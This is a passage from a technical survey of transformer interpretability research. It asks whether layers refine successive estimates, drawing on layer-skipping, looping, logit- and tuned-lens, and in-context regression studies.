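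In *LiteStage*, Kang, Song and Kim (2025) found that skipping layers made a 1.1-billion-parameter model write more tokens, so it sometimes took longer to answer than the full model. The model answered in three stages, first recalling facts, then analysing the options and finally summarising its conclusion. Skipping layers reduced accuracy most during the short summary, even though the text there was the most predictable.

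Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how skipping layers affects generated solutions. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that writes from left to right, kept 82% of its GSM8K score with two of its 28 layers skipped, 42% with four and 6% with six. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that repeatedly revises a whole passage, kept 94% with six of its 32 layers skipped. Its robustness may come partly from these revisions, which give it several chances to fix an error.

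The choice of which layers to skip matters greatly. Goel and colleagues ranked LLaDA's layers by how much each one changed the stream's direction, then skipped the eight that changed it least. They did this once with a rule against skipping adjacent layers and once without. The table shows the share of the original score that remained on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming test.

| Eight layers skipped | GSM8K | HumanEval |
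|---|---|---|
| Least change, no two neighbours | 94% | 60% |
| Least change, neighbours allowed | 40% | 8% |
| Evenly spaced | 71% | 30% |
| Random | 62% | 21% |

Without the rule, the procedure could pick the layers that looked most redundant individually, yet it did worse than a random choice. The remaining layers must be able to make up for the loss of a neighbour but not of a whole group. With six layers skipped, GSM8K scores were similar with the rule (94%) and without it (95%), so the damage doesn't grow smoothly as more layers are skipped. A stage could plausibly survive the loss of some of its layers but fail when too few remain. However, the two procedures also skipped different layers, so adjacency may not explain the whole difference.

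Successive estimates could produce the same pattern if the format of the estimate drifts from layer to layer. Deleting one layer would then give the next a slightly unfamiliar vector, and deleting several in a row would give it a very unfamiliar one. Belrose and colleagues found such a drift when they used one layer's tuned-lens decoder on another layer. The deletion results are therefore stronger evidence against refinement in a fixed format than against refinement in general.

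Some models also seem to have sharp boundaries. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) removed every possible run of neighbouring layers from the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, one run at a time, and tested each altered model on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy collapsed when they removed a run that included layers on both sides of layer 6, and also when they repeated such a run. Removing layers beyond layer 25 made little difference. Since the test was multiple-choice, this doesn't show that the late layers are useless for writing solutions.

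The boundary at layer 6 matched a sharp change in the output distributions researchers computed from each layer, although this evidence comes from a single model and benchmark. Such a boundary is hard to explain if the network is a stack of interchangeable layers that each refine the estimate. At least for the early part of the network, then, the effects of deleting several layers are best explained by stages that each contain several similar layers.

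### Repeating a block

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, 2026) start from the successive-estimates reading and reason that extra passes through a block of layers should refine the answer further. They ran a block of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times in a row, trying every possible start and end layer, and tested the model on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. Every choice of block lowered accuracy, in some cases almost to chance.

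Lys and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the repeated stream and the inputs the layers received in training. They therefore averaged the results of the extra passes with the ordinary result, which keeps the stream close to its usual state. When they repeated layers 10 to 13 this way, accuracy rose from 68.75% to 69.53%, which is within the margin of error of 1.3 points. They had chosen this block because it did best on the same test, which makes a positive result more likely. On GSM8K, which they did not use to choose the block, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.0%, again within the margin of error.

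Most changes for the Gemma models were small gains, while Llama 3 8B gained on some tests and lost on others. Random noise of the same size mostly lowered accuracy slightly, so the extra passes probably contain a little useful information. But the gains are far smaller than those of a stack of general refining blocks, where repeating a quarter of the blocks removes about 40% of the remaining error.

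Some blocks of layers can perhaps simply be repeated. Westerhoff and colleagues found that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice, without averaging, slightly improved its accuracy. This was the best result out of hundreds of blocks, so part of the improvement may be luck.

Much larger gains seem possible when the choice of layers depends on the problem. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) searched for a "program" for each maths problem that skips some layers and repeats others. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.3% with the layers in their ordinary order to 67.1% with skipping alone, 70.3% with repetition alone and 92.4% with both. For 71.9% of the problems that models already solved, a shorter program also worked.

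However, the search uses the correct answer to decide whether a program works, so it measures whether any of many attempts succeeds. If every altered program had an independent 5% chance of giving the right answer, 40 attempts would find at least one success 87% of the time. The 92.4% is therefore not an accuracy that the model could reach on new problems. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to choose a program without seeing the answer, which raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the easiest problems only from 51.1% to 54.6%.

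Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study and traced the chooser's gains to the format of the answers. The original prompt often led models to give answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept, or to reach the 50-token limit before finishing. Some programs fixed these problems, and using a single program for every question worked better than the chooser. With a prompt that prevented the format problem, the chooser's first choice was the ordinary layer order for every question in all six models.

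The successful programs did not behave much like extra rounds of refinement. When a program corrected a wrong answer using two or more changes, undoing just one of them broke the correction in 45–67% of cases, depending on the model. Programs also corrected wrong answers that were close to the right one about 1.5 times as often as unrelated ones, so many programs may only be making small adjustments to nearly correct answers. In five of the six models, harder problems needed repetition more often. This could be because they need more refinement or because they require a more thorough search.

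Feeding a trained block its own output usually does harm, which fits the staged reading better. Most blocks in these models therefore haven't learned a general step that improves any estimate they receive. The layers could still produce successive estimates when run in their ordinary order, with each layer correcting the particular errors left by earlier ones.

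## Tasks where the intermediate reading and the final answer disagree

If later layers correct the errors of earlier ones, readouts should improve with depth, and on average they do. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports tuned-lens results for 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The lens's top token was right 3.5% of the time before the first layer, and this share rose at every layer to 39.0% at the end. But adding up the shares of tokens that the lens first got right at each layer shows that it got 46.9% right at some point. So for about 8% of all tokens, or one in six of those the lens ever got right, it had the right token at some layer but the final output was wrong. Some of these were probably luck, since early readouts default to common words.

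Such cases contradict monotone improvement, the idea that each layer's readout is at least as good as the one before. They don't necessarily contradict claim 5, that later layers take the estimate as input and correct it, because a correction that helps on average can hurt in most cases. Suppose an early layer gives a word from the context a probability of 0.9 and a single rival 0.1, but the word is right only 60% of the time. If a later layer lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, the average loss falls from 0.98 to 0.67, but the loss on the 60% of prompts where the word was right rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

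### Words that rise and then fall

One attention head in the smallest GPT-2 makes this kind of correction. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 of the model's 12 layers, numbered from 0. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because they tend to copy words from the context. The head attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which helps make "war" the top prediction.

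An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. To find out what this head compares, McDougall and colleagues built the query from one token's unembedding vector and the keys from the tokens' embeddings after the first MLP. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the same token. The match was much weaker when they built the query from an input embedding. The head therefore matches the current prediction, in the format of the output step, to the same word in the text, rather than simply matching repeated words. They also measured the head's output when it attends to a single token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

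To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything it does except copy suppression and measured the change in the model's output:

effect explained = 1 − KL(only copy suppression kept) / KL(whole direct effect removed).

The result was 76.9% on ordinary web text. Most of the head's effect on the loss comes through its direct effect on the logits, so this figure covers most of what the head does.

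This is some of the best evidence for claim 5, because the head's response depends on what the stream currently predicts. A second head, in the last layer, suppresses words in the same way, but less so once the first head has lowered them. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name mover heads in the name-repeating task, these two heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. But the suppressing heads' response depended only partly on the name's unembedding direction, so they also use information that a logit lens would miss.

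In that task the copied name is the right answer, but the heads still lower its probability because they do this to copied words in general, much like the reduction from 0.9 to 0.6 above. The head in layer 10 makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether training produced the head to reduce overconfidence or to counter naive copying.

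A word's probability can also fall because the prompt forbids the word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France, that each had a natural one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

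For this last group of prompts, the logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability before layer 22 of the model's 28 layers, again numbered from 0. When the model obeyed, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22 at the end. When it disobeyed, the probability kept rising, to 0.86. Without the instruction, the word's final probability was about 0.93 for both groups of prompts. A word's probability can fall even when a layer raises its logit, because the logits of other words may rise more. The last MLP directly raised the forbidden word's logit in both cases, by 12.4 when the model disobeyed and by 9.7 when it obeyed.

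Rana then replaced the stream at the answer position with the stream from a run without the instruction. After the last layer, this amounts to replacing the output, so the increase of 0.38 in the obedient cases is the instruction's full effect on those prompts. The more informative replacement, at layer 25, raised the word's probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers therefore lowered the word almost as much when the stream came from a run without the instruction, so they must have got information about the instruction from earlier positions. A correcting layer would behave this way, but the two streams may already have been similar, since the word was near its peak in both.

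Copy suppression could explain part of this result, since the instruction puts the forbidden word into the context. A prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it would be a useful control.

A fall at the last layer can also come from a coding error. In the first version of Rana's paper, the code applied the final normalization twice at the last layer. For the corrected version, Rana reran every experiment and checked that the lens at the last layer reproduces the model's output exactly.

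### Late suppression in letter counting

Some researchers have concluded that late layers suppress right answers too. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word, with the right answers balanced among 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected by chance. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

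Linear classifiers could still recover the right count from the stream at the word's last token, with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Some of the information had apparently not reached that position in usable form.

To look for suppression, Datta and colleagues took about 100 wrongly answered prompts and used the logit lens to follow

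gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the right answer).

In the last layer, the probability of the model's favoured answer grew by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers attribute most of the gap's growth to the last two layers in Qwen and the last MLP in Llama, and conclude that these components suppress the right count.

The gap is a poor measure of suppression, however. If the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.50 and the right answer's from 0.04 to 0.30, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.20, even though the right answer has become more than seven times as probable. The choice of prompts also makes growth almost inevitable. The model got all of them wrong, so the gap must end above zero, and it starts near zero if the early readouts give numbers little probability. The measure therefore doesn't show that the right count was ever ahead.

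Their patching experiment is better evidence. They copied activations from one prompt into another with a different answer and measured how far this moved the model towards the first prompt's count. Patching one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the model away from that count, by 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts. At least one late component therefore pushes the model away from the right count. But they did not test whether the model counts correctly once such components are removed, as one would expect if earlier layers had computed the right answer and the last layers overrode it.

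### Answers that get worse with depth

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 language models up to 40 labelled examples of a task, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence, followed by a new item to label. In some prompts, every example had a wrong label, assigned by a consistent rule such as swapping "positive" and "negative". The researchers used the logit lens to measure how often each layer favoured the true label.

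In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples until about layer 13. After that, it rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. Halawi and colleagues call this decline overthinking. They then removed either all the layers after layer 16 or only one half of each of those layers. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy on 14 tasks, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

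| Version of GPT-J | Examples with wrong labels | Examples with right labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without the late layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Without late attention | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without late MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Attention in the late layers causes almost all of the decline. Removing late layers helped less in GPT-2 XL, where accuracy with wrong labels rose from 42.0% to 44.6%. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the increase from 45.2% to 46.1% was within the margin of error.

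Halawi and colleagues also identified late attention heads that copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing five of these heads, and leaving the rest of the network intact, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correctly labeled examples and prompts with incorrectly labeled ones. It hardly affected accuracy when the labels were correct.

A constant bias of the logit lens towards one label can't explain the decline, because the scoring corrects for it. In tasks with two labels, for instance, the scoring compared the true label's probability with its median over the dataset. Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to extend the overthinking results to more models.

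Whether the answer gets worse depends on which label counts as correct. A language model learns to predict text, and if a text has mislabelled 40 items by a consistent rule, the next label will probably follow the rule too. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the rule's label about twice as often after 40 examples as it had at first. The late layers may therefore have lowered the loss on the label the text implies while raising it on the true label.

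Overthinking is compatible with reading the layers as successive estimates, but it isn't evidence that the late heads use the earlier guess. A head that always added the copied label, whatever the stream already predicted, would produce the same decline. One could test whether the heads use the guess by editing it at layer 13 and checking whether they write something different.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* avoids the ambiguity about the target by using data with known probabilities. The experimenters gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states, and the chance of each letter depends on the current state. Anyone who knows the process can calculate the ideal prediction for the next letter.

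In one paper, a tuned lens was trained in the usual way, to match the model's own output, yet its readouts at early to middle layers were closer to the ideal prediction than that output was. The paper suggests that later layers shift the prediction towards patterns learned from ordinary text.

Another explanation doesn't require any middle layer to hold a better prediction. Suppose the ideal probability of a letter is 0.7, and the model's output fluctuates between 0.6 and 0.8 for reasons that a middle-layer decoder can't detect. Because the decoder is trained to match the output, it does best by always giving the average, 0.7. Its KL divergence from the ideal prediction is then zero, while that of the output averages 0.025. A decoder for a later layer could detect and reproduce more of the fluctuation, so its readouts would be worse, as in the experiment.

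The paper's interventions say more about what the layers do. They target the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. This is a sub-result, because the model can calculate the next letter's probabilities from it, while for most of the processes those probabilities aren't enough to recover the belief state. The experimenters edited the stream to represent a different belief and checked what later layers predicted. After the first third of the network, the prediction mostly followed the edited belief. When they made the edit earlier, later layers tended to erase its effect and restore the original prediction. (The Gemma models didn't follow this pattern.)

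Claim 5 predicts that an altered value will be restored if it is an estimate, while the staged-computation reading predicts that the new value will be carried forward if it is a sub-result. The same quantity seems to be restored at some depths and carried forward at others. Edits in the final third of the layers sometimes brought the output closer to the ideal prediction for the new belief than the unedited output was to the ideal prediction for the original belief. The last layers can evidently make a good prediction from a clean belief state, which is some evidence against the idea that they generally distort it.

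### Writes that a later layer erases

Researchers often judge a component only by its direct effect on the logits. This method, direct logit attribution, assumes that whatever the component writes to the residual stream stays there through the final layer.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head that breaks this assumption in a small four-layer transformer. With b for the head's output and a for the stream at some later point, they measured how much of b is still present:

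projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖².

The ratio is 1 if the stream still contains all of b and 0 if it contains none. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from the input that determines what these six heads write, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to that output.

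The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". Direct logit attribution attributes part of the model's preference for "bottom" over "top" to the first-layer head. But when Janiak and colleagues fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, its attribution hardly changed, so its contribution didn't depend on the cupboard sentence. Three other prompts gave the same result, while the attributions of four other heads changed sharply in the same test.

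Averaging over different prompts only partly solves the problem. On ordinary text, the credit given to the first-layer head correlated at −0.70 with the credit given to the erasing heads. The erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution, so someone who looked only at that head would greatly overestimate its effect.

Decoding the whole stream could be equally misleading. Support for "bottom" would rise in the first layer and fall in the third, which would look like a revised prediction even if the first layer had written only a temporary value for other components to use. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components clear such values to free space in the stream. However, Janiak and colleagues do not show what the head's output is for, and their results would also fit a nearly constant offset that later layers routinely remove.

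Hiding the write from the erasing heads can't distinguish a correction from a clean-up, because in both cases the heads subtract the write only when they can read it from the stream. The timing of an ablation is more informative. Suppose a token's direction becomes strong at layer 5 and disappears at layer 20, and layer 12 uses it to compute the answer. Replacing the direction with its average value will damage the answer only if done before layer 12. If the token was only a wrong guess, the replacement should do no harm at any depth. Gurnee and colleagues found such a window in Claude's arithmetic, where edits to the 21 changed the answer only around the layer that used it.

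A constant offset would also pass the averaging test, since replacing it with its average changes nothing. Janiak and colleagues fed the writing component an unrelated prompt, which distinguishes an offset from a guess because only a guess depends on the prompt.

### Answers that a probe finds but the output lacks

Sometimes the right answer is never the top choice in a readout, even though it can easily be decoded with a probe (a small decoder trained to read one property from the stream). In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) studied this in the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, using a task that required counting the animals of some kind mentioned in a passage. Even when Garcia considered only the digits 1 to 9, the model's top choice was right 13.7% of the time. A probe's estimate, rounded to the nearest whole number, was right 98.7% of the time.

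The probes explained more than 99% of the variance in the count through most of the network. A probe at the last token already explained 99.3% at layer 2, which leaves little for later layers to refine. The logit lens gave the right number on only 41.6% of prompts at its best layer, 26, and on 38.6% at the last layer. With 500 prompts, this 3-point drop could be chance, so there is little sign that later layers suppress the right answer.

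Garcia attributes the failure to geometry, since the directions that the probes use are almost perpendicular to the digits' unembedding vectors. Their absolute cosines average 0.016 and never exceed 0.032. Random directions average 0.013, and a probe for the model's own next token reached 0.115. The count would then be present in the stream but have little effect on the digits' scores in the output step.

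The cosines alone don't establish this explanation. A direction that tracks size needn't resemble any particular digit, because moving along it should favour larger digits over smaller ones. More importantly, Garcia found an equally low cosine, 0.015, on counting questions in more natural language, and the model answered 88.7% of those correctly. Later layers evidently convert the count into the right digit on those questions despite the poor alignment, so the failure on the artificial passages may occur in this conversion.

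Garcia tried two kinds of retraining:

- Retraining only the unembedding vectors of the nine digits raised accuracy among digits from 13.7% to 60.7%. When the model generated text freely, accuracy was 0%.
- Fine-tuning 7.67 million parameters in the attention layers gave an accuracy of 83.1% in free generation.

Retraining the digits' vectors amounts to fitting a new decoder at the last layer. It confirms that the information is available there (claim 1), but it doesn't show that the original network uses it as an answer. Fine-tuning the attention layers may have improved the model's counting. A more direct test would shift the stream along the probe's direction, say from a count of 3 to a count of 5, and let the unmodified later layers run. If the output moved towards 5, the network would be using that direction.

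Part of the disagreement arises because the model's output predicts the next token, which may not be the answer. On the artificial prompts, spaces and line breaks usually outranked every digit. When Garcia tripled the length of the digits' unembedding vectors, accuracy over the full vocabulary rose from 0% to 26.5%, almost matching the accuracy in that test when the model could choose only among digits. In chat format, the model's final answer was right 91% of the time, but its first token was the right digit on only 22% of prompts, because it usually began with a marker that opens its reasoning. A probe that finds the count at that point doesn't contradict the output, because the model isn't due to answer yet.

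These results contradict claim 4, that all layers keep the estimate in the same format. The layers could still be refining an estimate in a format that the lens can't decode, though the high accuracy at layer 2 suggests that the count is an intermediate result available almost from the start.

### Choosing a test

| Symptom | Possible causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| A token leads in the middle layers and then falls | A corrected guess, a sub-result that later layers have used, or rivals that gained more | Follow each token's logit separately. Then replace the token's direction with its average at one layer after another. Harm at early layers only points to a sub-result. |
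| The middle readout is right and the output is wrong | Late heads that copy misleading context, late suppression of the answer, or a decoder that computes or smooths the answer itself | Remove individual late components and let the rest run. Train a second decoder on an answer that the network has no reason to compute. |
| The gap between the wrong and right answers grows in the last layers | A push against the right answer, or a faster rise of the wrong one | Check whether the right answer was ever ahead, and whether removing the late components restores it. |
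| Direct logit attribution credits a component that seems irrelevant | A constant offset, or a write that later layers erase | Feed the component unrelated text and see whether its credit changes. Then measure its full effect. |
| A probe finds the answer but the logit lens doesn't | Another format, an ingredient that the network hasn't converted into an answer, or a position where the answer isn't due | Shift the stream along the probe's direction at a position where the answer comes next, and let the unmodified layers run. |
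| The logit lens and the output disagree at the last layer | An error in the code, such as normalizing twice | Compare the two distributions, which should match exactly. |

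## Networks built or trained to iterate

Nobody designed the method that an ordinary language model's layers use, so researchers have to infer whether those layers improve an estimate. This is easier when the task has a known solution method, the network repeats one block of layers, or training scores the answers of middle layers. Researchers can then work out beforehand what a layer should contain if it holds an estimate.

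### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

In a task called in-context linear regression, the prompt lists examples (x, y) that follow a rule y = w · x, and the network has to predict y for one more x, the query. Every prompt has a new w, so the network has to work out the rule from the examples. Gradient descent does this by starting at w = 0 and repeatedly moving w in the direction that reduces the squared error

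L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)².

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single linear attention layer, one without the softmax, can take one step of gradient descent. Each position holds an x and a y, with the query's y set to zero. The layer multiplies the query's x by each example's x, multiplies the result by that example's y, and sums over the examples.

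Take two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), so that the true w is 2, and a query of x = 3, for which the right answer is 6. With a learning rate of 0.3:

- In gradient descent, the slope of L at w = 0 is −(1 · 2 + 2 · 4)/2 = −5. The step moves w to 1.5, and the prediction is 4.5.
- In the attention layer, the products of the x values are 3 and 6. Multiplying them by the labels gives 6 and 24, and scaling the total of 30 by 0.3/2 gives 4.5.

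The same operation runs at the examples' positions, where it subtracts the current prediction from each label. This changes the labels from 2 and 4 to the remaining errors, 0.5 and 1. A second layer with the same weights uses these errors to add 1.125 to the query's prediction, which becomes 5.625. Over the two layers, the error on the query falls from 6 to 1.5 to 0.375.

This network refines an estimate by design, yet it would fail a simple test of claim 5, that later layers take the estimate as input and correct it. Suppose someone changes the query's prediction after the first layer from 4.5 to 9. The later layers still add 1.5 in total, so the output is 10.5, because they calculate their corrections from the errors stored at the examples' positions, which the edit did not change. If the edit also changes those errors to −1 and −2, the values that belong to w = 3, the next layer subtracts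 2.25 and moves the prediction back towards 6. A test that edits only one position can therefore fail to detect a correction mechanism that uses several.

Training does find this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its predictions nearly matched those of one well-tuned gradient step, even for inputs outside the training range, and its weights matched the hand-built ones after a simple rescaling. However, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a gradient step is the best such a layer can do on this kind of data. The step also starts from zero, so it has no earlier estimate to improve.

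In a more informative test, they ran the trained layer 50 times in a row, although training had used it only once. With full updates, the predictions soon diverged, as they did for gradient descent with the same step size. When each update was scaled to 75%, the loss fell steadily in both. Unlike most blocks in pretrained language models, the layer had learned a step that also works on its own output.

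With more layers, the trained networks beat the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a variant of gradient descent in which each layer improves the prediction and also transforms the x values so that later steps converge faster. For a network with five separate layers, von Oswald and colleagues had to fit ten numbers to get a close match, so this is weaker evidence than the single-layer match.

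### Faster than gradient descent

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a more realistic network, a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with ordinary softmax attention. They trained a new output step for every layer and compared each layer's errors with those of known algorithms after different numbers of steps. Gradient descent was far slower than the transformer, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps.

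A version of Newton's method fitted much better. In the one-weight problem, the exact solution is w = (1/S) · Σ xᵢyᵢ, where S is the sum of the squared x values. The method improves an estimate M of 1/S by repeating

new M = 2M − M · S · M.

In the example above, S is 5 and Σ xᵢyᵢ is 10. Starting from M = 0.1, the implied w goes from 1 to 1.5, then 1.875, then 1.992. Each iteration squares the relative error (0.5, 0.25, 0.0625, 0.004), whereas a step of gradient descent multiplies it by a constant. From layer 3 to layer 9, each transformer layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the layer before it. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched the result of 21 Newton iterations.

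Fu and colleagues compared the algorithm with a sequence of predictions, each from a separately trained decoder. They don't claim that the network runs this exact algorithm, since another fast method, BFGS, fitted in a similar way. They also trained an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the same task, and its predictions did not improve from layer to layer. This is some evidence against Blaine's view that separate decoders should improve with depth in any network.

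They also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations. In their construction, three layers set up the first M, each of the next k layers improves it, and the last five calculate the prediction. Before those last five layers, the labels stay at their own positions, so the query's residual stream contains nothing about them. The middle layers therefore hold successive estimates of M but no estimate of the output. The trained network must work differently, because decoders at the query's position could already predict y from its middle layers.

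Regression doesn't require iteration. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that calculates the least-squares answer directly for a simple case. The paper also calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear".

### Does this extend to language models?

Language models also learn from examples in a prompt, and some researchers have proposed that they do so by an internal form of gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, give several reasons to doubt this. One is that the regression networks were trained only on regression prompts, while language models are trained on general text. The regression experiments therefore show what a transformer can learn when its training requires it, but not what it learns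 from ordinary training.

Shen and colleagues' other arguments are less decisive. They point out that in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices would be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B, whereas the real matrices are much denser. But rotating the residual stream would fill in those zeros without changing what the network computes. They also point out that gradient descent on a batch ignores the order of the examples, whereas LLaMA-7B's output changed when they reordered eight examples. This rules out an exact equivalence, but a model that reads from left to right could still approximate gradient descent.

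*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) compared in-context learning, layer by layer, with ordinary gradient descent and with a variant in which a layer's change can depend only on the layers before it. The variant's hidden states were closer to those of in-context learning in all but three layers. For attention patterns, however, ordinary gradient descent was much closer in layers 12 to 17, and neither version fits a language model well in every layer.

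### Running one block many times

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly before it outputs a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn, which has three parts:

1. Two layers, the prelude, turn the tokens into vectors e.
2. A block R of four layers runs r times. It starts from random numbers s(0), and pass i computes s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)).
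3. Two more layers, the coda, and the unembedding turn the last state into probabilities.

The block receives e again on every pass. If the state is a single number, e is 1, and each pass computes s(i) = 0.5 · s(i−1) + e, the state approaches 2 from any start. From 0 it goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and from 10 it goes to 6, 4 and 3. Later passes therefore undo any change to the state, as the correcting layer does in the three-token network. If the block did not receive e, the state would shrink to zero whatever the prompt.

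During training, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random around an average of 32 and scored the output after the last one, so the coda had to produce a good prediction after few passes as well as many. This training made the state at the end of each pass an estimate of the output, but it never scored the states between the four layers of the block.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier states of four looped models with their states after 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model with an added loop all settled quickly. The fourth, Ouro, which doesn't receive its input again on each pass, kept drifting.

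In the models that settled, each layer of the block settled on a different vector, so the stream goes through a cycle in which some layers change it and others change it back. Because successive passes agree but successive layers do not, the successive-estimates reading can be right about the passes even when it is wrong about the layers inside them. Blayney and colleagues also found that each pass tends to repeat the kind of stages an ordinary transformer goes through once. In Ouro's later passes, the logit lens's accuracy on science questions fell in the early layers, which take the state out of the output format, and recovered by the end of the pass, after the later layers had put it back.

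An experiment on what makes a loop stable used small versions of Parcae in which a single number set how much of the old state carries over to the next pass. Perplexity stayed steady well beyond the 16 passes used in training when 25% carried over, but rose when 100% did. An ordinary residual network carries the whole stream over and doesn't get its input again, which may be one reason repeating its blocks usually does harm.

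### What lenses find inside the loop

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, decoded every layer of Huginn over 16 passes while it answered arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) * 2. They used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which runs the two coda layers before the unembedding. The rank of the final answer jumped up and down on every pass instead of improving smoothly, and the two lenses failed at different layers. The table gives examples of the top tokens.

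| State decoded | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the block's first layer | "5", "3", "1", "answer" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| After the block's fourth layer | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

The model's design explains much of this. Only the fourth layer's output ever goes to the coda, so that is the only layer where the coda lens shows what the model would answer if it stopped. The logit lens skips the coda, so at the fourth layer it decodes a vector that the coda's two layers have yet to convert. Someone who applied the logit lens only to that layer would conclude that the model had no answer until the end, even though its training required one after every pass.

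Lu and colleagues also looked for sub-results in 67 questions that the model answered correctly, such as 2 * 3 + 1, where the sub-result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model calculated in steps, the 6 should become prominent first. Instead, both numbers rose together over the first few passes, with the answer generally ahead. Around the sixth pass, the order reversed for most questions. The researchers see little evidence of step-by-step calculation. But their comparison token was "the", and any digit would probably rise faster than "the" on an arithmetic question, so an unrelated digit would have been a better control.

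Extra passes didn't replace written reasoning either. When Huginn had to answer school maths problems from GSM8K directly, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, and then stopped improving. With written reasoning it reached 24.9% under the same scoring.

Refinement is easier to see in a model that was first trained without a loop. In *Learning from Recurrence*, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) continued training the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B with four of its middle layers in a loop. At 95.6% of positions, the top token was the same after all four passes. Where it changed, the new token had been among the top five after the first pass 99.4% of the time. Accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 40.9% with one pass to 56.2% with four, so a few changed tokens were evidently enough to correct many wrong solutions.

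They then trained the block with only one pass, on text the model had written using four. Four-pass accuracy rose to 62.7%, and nearly all of this gain remained when they used the retrained block only from the second pass onwards. So what the block learned from first-pass states also helped on later ones, as one would expect if every pass does a similar kind of refinement. But every readout in this model goes through five more layers, so the state inside the loop could be less like an answer than the readouts make it look.

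More passes don't always help. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows four examples in which the prediction moves towards the right token as the number of passes grows, and one in which it starts at the right token and moves away from it.

### One layer in place of six

The table-predicting transformers that Balef and colleagues studied learn from labelled examples in the prompt, like the regression networks, but have ordinary separate layers. Skipping most middle and late layers did little harm. According to the layer-by-layer decoders, performance dropped just after the skipped layer and recovered in later layers, but it usually did not recover when the skipped layer was an early one. Part of the drop may come from the decoders, which were not trained on vectors from a network with a skipped layer. Repeating a layer helped slightly in some models, including LimiX-16M and the first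 version of TabPFN. But swapping layers did more damage than it does in language models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all the layers perform the same step.

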